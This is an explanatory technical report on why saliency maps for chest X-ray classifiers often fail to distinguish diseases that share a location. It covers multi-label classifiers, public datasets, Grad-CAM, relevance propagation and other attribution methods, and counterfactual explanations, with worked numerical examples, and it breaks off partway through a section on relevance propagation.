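# Why saliency maps fail to tell diseases apart in medical images, and what counterfactual explanations offer instead

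## Chest X-ray classifiers and the saliency maps used to explain them

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a radiograph and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list. A finding is an abnormality that a radiologist would report, such as fluid around a lung or an enlarged heart. On some findings, these networks perform about as well as specialists. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared its best model with three radiologists on 500 imaging studies. On three of the five findings examined, the model did better than each radiologist alone, but not better than their majority vote. The comparison did not include a significance test. A probability alone gives a doctor nothing to check, so developers often add a saliency map, also called an attribution map, which is a heatmap over the image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to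 the classifier's output. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed for an already trained model without changing the model.

A saliency map gives a location, but several diseases can affect the same part of the chest, so the location alone may not distinguish them. Newer work uses counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the classifier to drop or adopt a particular diagnosis. For example, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, altered an X-ray that their classifier had rated positive for fluid around the lung until the rating turned negative. In the altered X-ray, the curved upper edge of the fluid had disappeared.

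### How a multi-label classifier works

A classifier for everyday photographs usually picks one class out of many, and its probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for "cat" leaves less for "dog". Chest X-ray models are instead multi-label classifiers, which give each finding its own probability of being present, because a patient can have an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs at the same time. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) labeled each film with a row of eight zeros and ones, one per disease. A film with none of the eight diseases got all zeros.

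The first and largest part of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and textures, while later ones respond to larger and more specific structures. The grids also become smaller in later layers. Irvin and colleagues used a 121-layer network called DenseNet-121 on images of 320 by 320 pixels. By its last convolutional layer, the network has reduced each image to 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 positions.

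What follows is simple arithmetic. A pooling step replaces each feature map by its average, and for every finding the network forms a weighted sum of those averages. For a finding $c$:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad p^c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y^c}}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of feature map $k$ for finding $c$, and $b^c$ is a learned constant. $y^c$ is the class score, or logit. The second formula, the sigmoid, converts it into a probability $p^c$ between 0 and 1: a class score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2.7 becomes about 0.94. *Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification via Deep Learning* (2022) counts any probability above 0.50 as a positive detection. An early and well-known model, *CheXNet* (2017), had the same structure but only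 one output, for pneumonia, compared with fourteen in Irvin and colleagues' model.

Training adjusts the weights and filters to reduce a loss, which in the basic version is a sum with one term per finding:

$$L = -\sum_c \left[\, t^c \log p^c + (1-t^c)\log(1-p^c)\,\right]$$

where $t^c$ is 1 if the label marks the finding as present and 0 if it marks it as absent. Two features of this setup matter for explanation. All findings draw on the same feature maps, and only the last set of weights belongs to one finding alone. And the labels apply to whole images. Nothing in the loss rewards the network for using the right part of the film, so any location that one extracts from it afterwards is a by-product.

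### The datasets

Research on explaining these models often uses four public collections of chest X-rays. Wang and colleagues assembled ChestX-ray8 at the US National Institutes of Health, and Irvin and colleagues built CheXpert from X-rays taken at Stanford Hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) added labels to the MIMIC-CXR images, which come from emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) collected the X-rays in *VinDr-CXR* from two hospitals in Hanoi.

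| Dataset | Images | Labels | Origin of the labels | Marked locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8 | 108,948 | 8 | Text mining of radiology reports | Boxes on 983 images |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 14 | Rule-based program run on reports; radiologists for the validation and test sets | None in the original release |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 14, same list as CheXpert | Two rule-based programs run on reports | None |
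| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | 28 | 17 radiologists | Boxes for 22 findings |

Labels taken from reports are cheap to produce but contain errors. A program searches the text for each finding and classifies every mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Johnson and colleagues tested this against 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that a radiologist had relabeled by hand. The program was good at finding mentions of pleural effusion, with an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections). It was much worse at recognizing when the report's author was unsure, scoring no higher than 0.59 for any finding. This matters because uncertainty is common in these reports. In CheXpert, uncertain mentions of consolidation are almost twice as frequent as positive ones.

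The choice of dataset also limits what an experiment can test. ChestX-ray8 has no label for edema or consolidation. VinDr-CXR has a label for edema, but by majority vote of its radiologists, only one of the 15,000 training scans and none of the 3,000 test scans show it, so its boxes can't help check an edema map. MIMIC-CXR, the largest of the four, is still used for training, for example as the primary dataset in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025).

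### What five common findings look like on a film

Irvin and colleagues chose five findings for their main comparison, based on clinical importance and frequency, and work on explanations often uses the same five. Air is dark on a radiograph, while fluid and soft tissue are pale. Healthy lungs are mostly air, so much of reading a chest X-ray is deciding why part of the lung is whiter than it should be.

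Pleural effusion is fluid in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall. In an upright patient, it sinks into the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Radiologists describe the filled angle as blunted. A larger effusion forms a white layer whose upper edge curves up toward the chest wall. This curved edge is the meniscus that disappeared in the example from Singla and colleagues.

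Edema is fluid in the tissue and air spaces of the lung. It tends to appear as a haze on both sides, with blurred blood vessels, and often comes with an enlarged heart, because heart failure is a frequent cause. It can be subtle. Irvin and colleagues show a film with faint opacities in the middle and lower parts of both lungs. Their model gave it a 0.824 probability of edema, but two radiologists, reading independently, had rated it negative or unlikely.

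Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, identified when the heart is more than half as wide as the chest cavity. In consolidation, fluid, pus, blood or cells fill the small air sacs, leaving an ill-defined white area in one lobe, in several places or across the lung. Atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung. The collapsed part is also white, but it has lost volume, so neighboring structures such as the diaphragm may shift toward it.

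The evidence for cardiomegaly is the outline of the heart, while the other four often appear in the same region, the lower lungs. In one report that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the radiologist describes opacities at both lung bases that "could be due to atelectasis", cannot rule out infection, and notes a possible small effusion on the right and mild congestion of the vessels. The labeling program gave this one film a positive label for effusion and uncertain labels for atelectasis, pneumonia and edema, and several of these labels concern the same region. Atelectasis and consolidation are especially hard to separate. According to Irvin and colleagues, radiology reports very commonly list the two as alternatives, and the radiologists who reviewed such films often settled on atelectasis. Diseases also often occur together. In ChestX-ray8, 4,017 of the 6,331 films labeled with effusion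 have at least one other disease label.

### The families of saliency map

Saliency maps have been the default explanation in this field for years. Singla and colleagues call a class-specific heatmap over the input image the most common form of explanation in medical imaging. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2023 to 2025. Its examples of post-hoc explanation are still saliency maps, class activation mapping and feature attribution, which all belong to the same broad group.

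The oldest kind uses plain gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the image-specific class saliency map, which in its usual form is

$$S^c_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$. A large value means that a slight change in that pixel would move the class score a lot. The map has the full resolution of the image, but it tends to be speckled. It also fails to separate pixels that support a class from pixels that count against it, as Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning*, point out.

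Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through the network's ReLUs, the units between convolutions that set negative values to zero. An ordinary gradient stops at every ReLU that was inactive for the image. Guided backpropagation also discards the gradient wherever it is negative, which leaves only pathways that raise the score and produces a much cleaner picture.

Layer-wise relevance propagation measures importance by dividing up the class score instead of using the gradient. It works backward from the output, and at each layer it divides every unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. The total therefore stays roughly constant from layer to layer. The shares that reach the pixels make up the map.

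Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

As before, $y^c$ is the class score for finding $c$, $A^k$ is feature map $k$, $A^k_{ij}$ is its value at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions. The gradient averaged over the grid, $\alpha_k^c$, measures how important feature map $k$ is for the class. The map $L^c$ is the sum of the feature maps weighted by importance, and the ReLU removes negative values so that only evidence in favor of the class remains. For a network with the pooling step described earlier, $\alpha_k^c$ equals the weight $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM then gives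 the same map as an older method, class activation mapping, except for that factor and the final ReLU. Wang and colleagues used class activation mapping to draw one heatmap per disease.

The formula also explains why the map is coarse. $L^c$ has only one value for each position in the last feature maps. These form a 14-by-14 grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and a 10-by-10 grid in a DenseNet-121 with 320-pixel input. Software then interpolates the grid to the size of the radiograph, which produces smooth blobs. On a film about 40 centimeters wide, each cell of a 10-by-10 grid covers about four centimeters of the patient, far more than a blunted costophrenic angle. Wang and colleagues enlarged the grid to 32 by 32 for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but the boxes they derived from it were still often larger than the ones a radiologist had drawn. Grad-CAM can also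 use an earlier layer with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it separates classes much less well there.

Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. The simplest version, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the classifier, until it has covered the whole image. A patch is considered important if covering it lowers the score.

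LIME first groups neighboring pixels of similar brightness into superpixels. It then switches off random combinations of them, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the superpixels' scores. SHAP borrows from game theory and treats the regions of an image as players who jointly produce the output. A region's score is the average change in the output when that region is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the regions. With $n$ regions there are $2^n$ combinations, so in practice programs sample or approximate. Singla and colleagues note that all these methods share a weakness on medical images. A lung with a gray square or a blurred patch doesn't look like a real patient's, so the classifier's output for such an image may not reveal much about its behavior on real ones.

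Each of these methods takes as input a target class, the finding whose prediction is to be explained. The gradient methods differentiate the score $y^c$ for that finding, relevance propagation starts from the same score, and LIME and SHAP track the output for the same finding. For a model with fourteen outputs, each method can therefore produce fourteen maps per film. Each map is class-specific by construction, but the maps may still look alike. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that, on ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for a cat as for the dog beside it.

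## The argument that a location does not identify a disease

When the maps for two diseases look alike, a doctor can't use them to find out why the classifier reported one disease rather than the other. Singla and colleagues built their case for counterfactual explanations on this problem, first in a 2021 preprint and then in the version that *Medical Image Analysis* published in 2023. Their argument has four steps:

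1. A saliency map shows where in the image the important evidence lies.
2. Different diagnoses can affect the same part of the anatomy.
3. The maps for different diagnoses can therefore coincide.
4. So a map can't show which features of the image led to which diagnosis.

The preprint by Singla and colleagues gives the example of pleural effusion and edema, which may both appear in the lower lung, so a heatmap over that region fits either one. To tell them apart, a doctor would have to know whether the classifier responded to the meniscus of an effusion or to the haze of edema. The researchers call the location the "where" and the imaging features the "what". They expect a thorough explanation to cover both and to show how changing the features would change the decision.

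The first step holds more strictly for some methods than for others. Grad-CAM adds up all the feature maps, so each value in the result has a position but no record of which feature it came from. Pixel-level methods keep a little more. Guided backpropagation produces fine outlines, in which a reader might recognize a meniscus. A plain gradient would even show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the class score, if the usual formula didn't discard the sign. But none of these maps shows what the region would have to look like for the classifier to decide differently.

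The fourth step also doesn't depend on overlap between diseases, although the order of the argument suggests it does. A map that contains only locations leaves out the features even when no other disease has the same map. Overlap only makes the omission easy to notice.

The same argument applies outside medicine. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrated it with a photograph of a dog and two heatmaps. One heatmap marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, yet the two are essentially the same. Rudin accepts that a saliency map can help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but it does not show what the classifier does with the rest.

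Rudin also criticizes the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label. A heatmap that covers the dog looks convincing when labeled "husky", and a reader who never sees the map for "flute" has no reason to doubt it. The maps could be identical for every class even if the model were always wrong. For a chest X-ray model, a similar precaution would be to draw the maps for all fourteen findings, including those the classifier rated as absent.

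Rudin, however, proposes a different remedy from Singla and colleagues. She argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. She therefore recommends building models that people can understand from the start. Her objection also applies to counterfactual images computed for an existing classifier, so her paper supports the criticism of saliency maps but not this alternative.

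### A worked example

The following example is constructed, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that the last layer of a classifier has only two feature maps, each with 2 by 2 positions. One responds to a meniscus and the other to haze. On a certain film, their values are

$$A^{\text{meniscus}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\text{haze}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

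Both features are strongest in the lower left corner. The classifier uses them differently for the two findings. Effusion gives the meniscus a weight of 1 and the haze a weight of 0.2, while edema gives the meniscus 0.2 and the haze 1. Up to a constant factor, the Grad-CAM maps are the weighted sums of the feature maps:

$$L^{\text{effusion}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^{\text{edema}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4.8&1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

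A common measure of how alike two maps are is cosine similarity. It treats each map as a list of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists. For maps without negative values, it runs from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for maps that differ only in overall brightness. Here it is

$$\frac{4.8\times 4.8+0.2\times 1.0}{\sqrt{4.8^2+0.2^2}\,\sqrt{4.8^2+1.0^2}}\approx 0.99$$

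On a film, both maps would appear as the same bright patch in the lower left corner.

The classifier averages each weighted sum over the four positions and adds a constant, here −0.75 for both findings. The class score for effusion is 5/4 − 0.75 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.62. For edema, the score is 5.8/4 − 0.75 = 0.7, and the probability is 0.67. Both probabilities are above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier reports both findings. The table shows how the probabilities change when one feature, or one corner of the grid, is set to zero.

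| Change | Effusion | Edema |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Meniscus deleted | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Haze deleted | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Lower left corner deleted, both features | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Deleting the meniscus reverses the decision on effusion and hardly affects the one on edema. Deleting the haze does the opposite. These two deletions distinguish the findings, even though the saliency maps for effusion and edema are almost identical. Deleting the whole corner reverses both decisions, so it distinguishes them no better than the maps do.

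The reason is that a saliency map discards how much each feature contributes to the class score. The formula given earlier has one term, $w_k^c A^k_{ij}$, for every combination of a feature $k$ and a position $(i,j)$, and the map sums these terms over the features at each position. Summing over the positions instead would keep each feature's contribution. The meniscus then contributes 1.00 to the effusion score and the haze 0.25, while for edema the contributions are 0.20 and 1.25. The cosine similarity between these two pairs is only 0.39, so the network does contain the information that distinguishes the two findings.

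Listing the contributions of the features wouldn't solve the problem in practice, because none of the 1,024 final feature maps of a DenseNet-121 comes with a name such as "meniscus". A counterfactual image needs no names, since it shows the altered film and the doctor can see what has changed. The example makes this look easier than it is, because the meniscus vanishes while the haze stays unchanged. Removing fluid from a real film would probably change many features at once.

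### Shared location and class insensitivity

Both maps in the example are accurate, but they don't help to tell the findings apart because the evidence for effusion and the evidence for edema lie in the same corner. This report calls that situation shared location. Two maps can also look alike because of class insensitivity, a fault of the explanation method. In that case the maps are inaccurate, because they hardly change with the target class even though the model uses different evidence for the two findings.

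A small change to the example shows the difference. Suppose that the strong haze response moves from the lower left corner to the upper right:

$$A^{\text{haze}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The probabilities stay at 0.62 and 0.67, since averaging ignores position. The accurate maps now differ, with the peak for effusion in the lower left and the peak for edema in the upper right, and their cosine similarity drops to 0.38. A faulty method that adds the two feature maps without the class weights would mark both corners equally strongly for both findings. A reader would wrongly conclude that the two findings share their evidence.

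A reader cannot tell which case it is from two near-identical heatmaps, but covering a region and rerunning the classifier can help. With the haze in its new position, covering the lower left corner lowers the effusion score from 0.62 to 0.38 but the edema score only from 0.67 to 0.62. In the original example, covering that corner lowered both scores by almost 0.3.

A better saliency method could fix class insensitivity but not shared location, because even a perfect map of locations would be the same for both findings. The case for adding counterfactual images therefore rests mainly on shared location. If all overlap between maps came from faulty methods, fixing the methods would be enough to separate the diseases, although the maps would still not show the features.

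Singla and colleagues don't separate the two cases, and their illustration seems to belong to the wrong one. The main text shows one film with maps for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, drawn by layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real film. In the preprint, they describe the maps for the two findings as highlighting almost the same region. In the journal version, they present the film as an example of diagnoses that affect the same anatomy. But the two findings appear in different places, cardiomegaly in the outline of the heart and effusion in the recess at the costophrenic angle.

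The same study also includes a difference map for each finding, the pixel-by-pixel difference between two altered versions of the film, one that the classifier rates negative and one that it rates positive. The difference map for cardiomegaly concentrated on the heart and the one for effusion on the recess. If the classifier does use these separate regions, the similar saliency maps are a case of class insensitivity. Rudin's similar maps for husky and flute are probably another case, since the photograph contains no flute that could be in the same place as the dog. She attributes such similarity to the fact that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class.

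The X-ray example is a single film, which can't settle the matter, and there are two other reasons for caution. Singla and colleagues point out in the supplement that cardiomegaly and effusion both accompany edema caused by heart failure and often occur together. A classifier could therefore have learned to treat a large heart as evidence of effusion. Overlapping maps would then be accurate about the model, even though the anatomical signs are in different places. They also trained a separate image generator for each finding, so part of the separation between the difference maps could come from the generators rather than the classifier.

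### Objections to the argument

Saliency maps for different diseases should overlap when the diseases affect the same place. Effusion and edema both affect the lower lung, and a map that separated them artificially would be worse. Singla and colleagues largely agree with this defense of saliency maps. They tested how well several maps locate important regions by deleting pixels in order of importance, filling the gaps from the surroundings and recording how the classifier's probability fell. The area under the resulting curve is small if the probability falls early. On 500 films that the classifier had rated above 0.9, the average area for Grad-CAM was 0.045 for cardiomegaly, 0.058 for effusion and 0.035 for edema. They conclude that all the methods they compared find the important regions, and that the advantage of counterfactual images is the additional information about features.

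The deletion test checks one finding at a time, so two identical maps can both pass it if the region matters for both findings, as the last row of the table above illustrates. Singla and colleagues add that the films stop looking like X-rays as the test deletes more pixels, and that the classifier behaves inconsistently on them.

The preprint's difference maps also show only locations, and the maps for different diseases can overlap, as saliency maps can. In its example for edema, the altered film has a wider heart and a blurred left costophrenic recess, and the difference map highlights the recess, which also changes for effusion. To tell the two findings apart, a reader has to look at the altered films as well as the difference maps.

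A radiologist who sees a heatmap over the lower left lung can look there and recognize a meniscus. This may well be enough if the map is meant to draw attention to a spot the reader may have missed, but it doesn't work as a check on the classifier's reasoning. Suppose the classifier in the example had learned its weights the wrong way round, so that it used mainly the haze for effusion and mainly the meniscus for edema. The two maps would trade places, and since they are almost identical, nobody would notice. A radiologist would find a meniscus in the highlighted corner and take it as confirmation that the classifier had detected effusion correctly.

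Comments from radiology residents suggest that readers fill the gap with assumptions. Singla and colleagues showed twelve residents a classifier's decisions on cardiomegaly for six films. When the residents saw a decision without an explanation, 23 of the 72 responses either justified their understanding by saying that the decision was right or assumed that the system reasoned as they did. One resident supposed that it was comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, although nothing on the screen indicated this. After seeing a saliency map, another wrote, "i understand where it examined but not how that means definite cardiomegaly". These are individual remarks about one finding, but they accurately describe the gap between location and features.

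One objection is that many findings don't overlap, so the argument may matter less in practice. Of the ten pairs among the five findings described earlier, four include cardiomegaly, the only finding with its own location on the film. The other six pairs often share the lower lungs, but not always. Singla and colleagues claim only that different diagnoses "may" affect the same regions, and their main text doesn't count how often the maps coincide. Their argument shows that overlap can happen, but measurements are needed to determine how common it is and how much of it is due to class insensitivity.

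Where findings don't overlap, an accurate map helps tell them apart, because a patch over the heart suggests something different from a patch over the costophrenic angle, but it still doesn't identify the feature the classifier used. Some residents complained that the saliency maps for cardiomegaly covered parts of the heart but not its border, where radiologists measure its width. Such a map doesn't show whether the classifier estimated the heart's size or responded to something else in the same area, such as the wires of a pacemaker, which patients with heart disease are more likely to have.

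Singla and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on the pacemaker by removing it from the image. In 300 films that showed a pacemaker and that the classifier had rated positive for cardiomegaly, they located the device with an object detector and filled in the area from its surroundings. The classifier's prediction changed by only 0.03 on average, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the pacemaker, at least not on most of the films.

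## Why maps for different classes come out alike, and attempts to repair them

Maps for two findings can coincide because the findings share a location, because the mapping method is insensitive to class, or because the classifier uses the same features for both. The calculations behind the common types of map show how each cause works.

### Overlap in class activation maps

In a network that averages its feature maps before the last layer, the class activation map for finding $c$ is, before the final ReLU, the weighted sum $M^c=\sum_k w_k^c A^k$. To compare it with the map for finding $d$, one multiplies the two position by position and adds up the products:

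$$\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}M^d_{ij}=\sum_{k,l} w_k^c\,w_l^d\,G_{kl},\qquad G_{kl}=\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}A^l_{ij}$$

The number $G_{kl}$ measures the spatial overlap between feature maps $k$ and $l$. It is large when both are strong at the same positions and zero when they never meet. Writing $w_c$ for the list of all weights of finding $c$, the cosine similarity of the two maps is

$$\cos(M^c,M^d)=\frac{w_c^{\top}G\,w_d}{\sqrt{w_c^{\top}G\,w_c}\;\sqrt{w_d^{\top}G\,w_d}}$$

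The weights stay fixed after training, but $G$ changes from film to film. The same two findings can therefore have clearly different maps on one film and nearly identical maps on another.

If the feature maps are equally strong and never overlap, $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the similarity of the maps equals the similarity of the class weights. At the other extreme, all feature maps have the same shape $S$ and differ only in strength, so that $A^k=g_kS$. With $S$ scaled to length one, $G_{kl}=g_kg_l$. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same row, which means that it has rank one. The map then becomes

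$$M^c=\Big(\sum_k w_k^c\,g_k\Big)\,S$$

The class weights now affect only the number multiplying $S$, so all classes get the same map up to sign and scale. That number and the constant $b^c$ determine the class score, so the scores can still differ widely, and a classifier can separate two findings well on a film where their maps are indistinguishable.

In the worked example, where the meniscus and the haze are both strongest in the lower left corner, the matrix is

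$$G=\begin{pmatrix}16&16\\16&17\end{pmatrix}$$

Its second row is almost a copy of the first. With the weights (1, 0.2) for effusion and (0.2, 1) for edema, the formula gives $23.24/\sqrt{23.08\times 24.04}\approx 0.99$, the same value as comparing the maps directly, even though the cosine similarity of the weights is only 0.38.

The eigenvalues of $G$, about 32.5 and 0.49, show why the difference between the findings nearly disappears in the maps. The large eigenvalue belongs roughly to the sum of the two features and the small one to their difference, meniscus minus haze. Effusion and edema have almost the same weight on the sum and nearly opposite weights on the difference. A component's size in the map is its weight multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The component that the two findings share therefore has a size of almost 5 in each map, while the component that distinguishes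 them has a size of only about 0.4. When the haze moves to the upper right corner, the off-diagonal entries of $G$ drop to zero, and the similarity of the maps falls to 0.38, the same as the similarity of the weights.

Real feature maps also tend to have some background activity across the film, which pushes $G$ toward rank one. Writing $\bar A^k$ for the average of feature map $k$ over the $Z$ positions,

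$$G_{kl}=Z\,\bar A^k\bar A^l+\sum_{i,j}\big(A^k_{ij}-\bar A^k\big)\big(A^l_{ij}-\bar A^l\big)$$

The first term is always a rank-one matrix. The more evenly the features spread over the film, the more this term dominates, and the less the class weights can change the shape of the map.

Maps for different classes can also look alike because the class weights are similar. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this for classifiers that distinguish closely related species. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds and differ mainly in their wings. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the maps for the two species are nearly identical because the blue body raises both class scores. These maps are accurate, since the classifier does use the same feature for both species, but they don't show what distinguishes the two.

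In *CASE*, Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025) tested how common the problem is on ordinary photographs. For each image, they drew one map for the classifier's first choice and one for its second, and measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. They tested whether the median overlap was below one half, which is a lenient standard. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks.

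The exception was DenseNet-201, a larger version of the DenseNet-121 used in many chest X-ray models, where the result depended on the layer. Grad-CAM passed at the last convolution but failed at the normalization layer that follows it, directly before pooling. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse activity at the last convolution, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active on average, compared with about a thousand at the normalization layer. This fits the formula, since more active feature maps leave more room for overlap. But the last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that the network pools, so a map drawn there leaves out most of the evidence behind the score. The normalization layer covers all 1,920, and its maps for the two classes largely coincided.

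Maps for two classes can look alike because the evidence for both is in the same place or because the method is insensitive to class, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. A classifier's second-ranked class often looks like the first, such as "cliff" for a photograph of a valley, so accurate maps for the two classes should overlap.

### Coarse grids, lost signs and rescaling

Three routine steps in drawing a map can remove differences that the network still contains. One is reducing the image to a coarse grid. *C2A* (Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which a DenseNet-121 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. On a film 40 centimeters wide, each cell is almost six centimeters wide. Two signs several centimeters apart can fall in the same cell, where they overlap completely. If a single cell covered the whole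 film, $G$ would have rank exactly one.

Interpolating the maps back to the size of the film makes them look even more alike. Suppose two maps each have one nonzero cell, and the two cells are side by side. On the grid, the maps' cosine similarity is 0. Bilinear interpolation spreads each peak into a tent that reaches the center of the next cell, which raises the similarity to about 0.25 even though the classifier hasn't changed.

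The final ReLU discards evidence against a class. For example, a classifier might treat a white area in the lower lung as evidence for both atelectasis and consolidation, with a strength of 4 in each map. It might also treat a raised diaphragm, a sign of lost volume, as evidence against consolidation, with a strength of −4. Before the ReLU, the two maps would have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The ReLU would delete the −4, making the maps identical. The ReLU can also make maps less alike by deleting negative evidence that two findings share.

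Finally, most software rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest color, which hides how strong the evidence is. If both edema weights in the worked example were half as large, the probability of edema would fall from 0.67 to 0.49 and the classifier would no longer report it, but the displayed map would look the same.

These steps do the most damage when $G$ is close to rank one, because the maps then differ mainly in sign and scale. The ReLU empties negative maps, and rescaling makes the positive ones equally bright.

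### Findings that occur together in training

Diseases that often occur together might also lead a network to use the same features for both. The loss function gives a reason to expect this. For one film, its derivative with respect to a weight in the last layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c}=(p^c-t^c)\,\bar A^k$$

where $p^c$ is the predicted probability and $t^c$ the label. Two findings share the averages $\bar A^k$, so their updates differ only through $p^c-t^c$. If their labels agree on most films, training pushes their weights in similar directions.

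The labels overlap considerably. In the CheXpert training set, Gogineni and colleagues found effusion in 51% of the studies with edema, edema in 34% of those with effusion, and atelectasis in 64% of those with consolidation. But they counted uncertain labels as positive, and radiology reports often name atelectasis and consolidation as alternatives. The 64% therefore includes films on which the radiologist was undecided between the two, as well as films that show both.

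There is much less evidence from inside the networks. Gogineni and colleagues write that standard classifiers often produce a single compromised map for the whole image, and that they tend to focus on the heart and the middle of the chest even for lung diseases. They support this with example heatmaps, but don't compare the class weights of different findings or test whether co-occurring findings rely on the same feature maps. A network could also learn separate features for two findings that often occur together, because telling them apart lowers its training loss on films that show only one. There are many such films for effusion and edema, since about a third of the effusion studies also show edema.

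Their remedy changes the classifier to give each finding a separate attention map, a set of weights over the 49 positions that add up to one, which the network uses instead of the plain average. A second step combines the evidence for each finding with the evidence for the others, starting from how often the findings occur together in the training data. The mean area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.895, compared with 0.887 for the best competing design. In an example film, the maps for atelectasis and effusion marked different parts of the lung.

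This approach requires training a new model, so it can't explain an existing one. The second step also partly undoes the separation. The edema map covers both the lungs and the heart, which Gogineni and colleagues attribute to evidence from other findings, such as cardiomegaly. The formula for the class score separates a finding's own evidence from evidence from other findings, but a reader can't tell which of the two a bright heart in the edema map represents.

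### Why relevance propagation can lose the target class

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a different problem, which can make maps coincide even if the evidence for two classes lies in different places. A popular version of the method, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions when it divides the class score among the units below. In matrix form, the relevance $r_l$ at layer $l$ is

$$r_l=Z_l^+\,r_{l+1}$$

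where each column of $Z_l^+$ contains the shares that one unit of the upper layer gives to the units below it. All the entries are zero or positive, and each column adds up to one. The finished map is a product of such matrices, applied to a vector $v_c$ that contains the class score in the position of the target class and zeros elsewhere:

$$r_0=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,v_c$$

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one as its length grows. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit, and excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles to each other. A rank-one matrix has the form $\bar c\,\gamma^{\top}$, where $\bar c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors, so that

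$$\bar c\,\gamma^{\top}v_c=(\gamma^{\top}v_c)\,\bar c$$

The factor in parentheses is a single number, so the map for every target class is a multiple of $\bar c$. Rescaling removes the differences in that number, so the last layer, which distinguishes the classes, no longer affects the map.

Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix, which have no negative entries, span a cone. Multiplying by the next non-negative matrix can only mix these columns with positive weights, so the new columns lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with every further layer until all its vectors point in nearly the same direction.

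Relevance vectors for different classes can become nearly parallel within a few layers. Suppose a network has two units per layer, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left unit and another with all of it on the right. After one layer, their relevance vectors are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The similarity rises to 0.88 after two layers and 0.99 after four. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, a standard image network, and found that the directions became equal to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

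Convolutions slow convergence because a small filter mixes only neighboring positions. A filter that covers a single position causes convergence only within that position, so the class can still influence how relevance spreads across the image. But when the last layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, as in ResNet-50, a few 3-by-3 filters can connect most of the grid.

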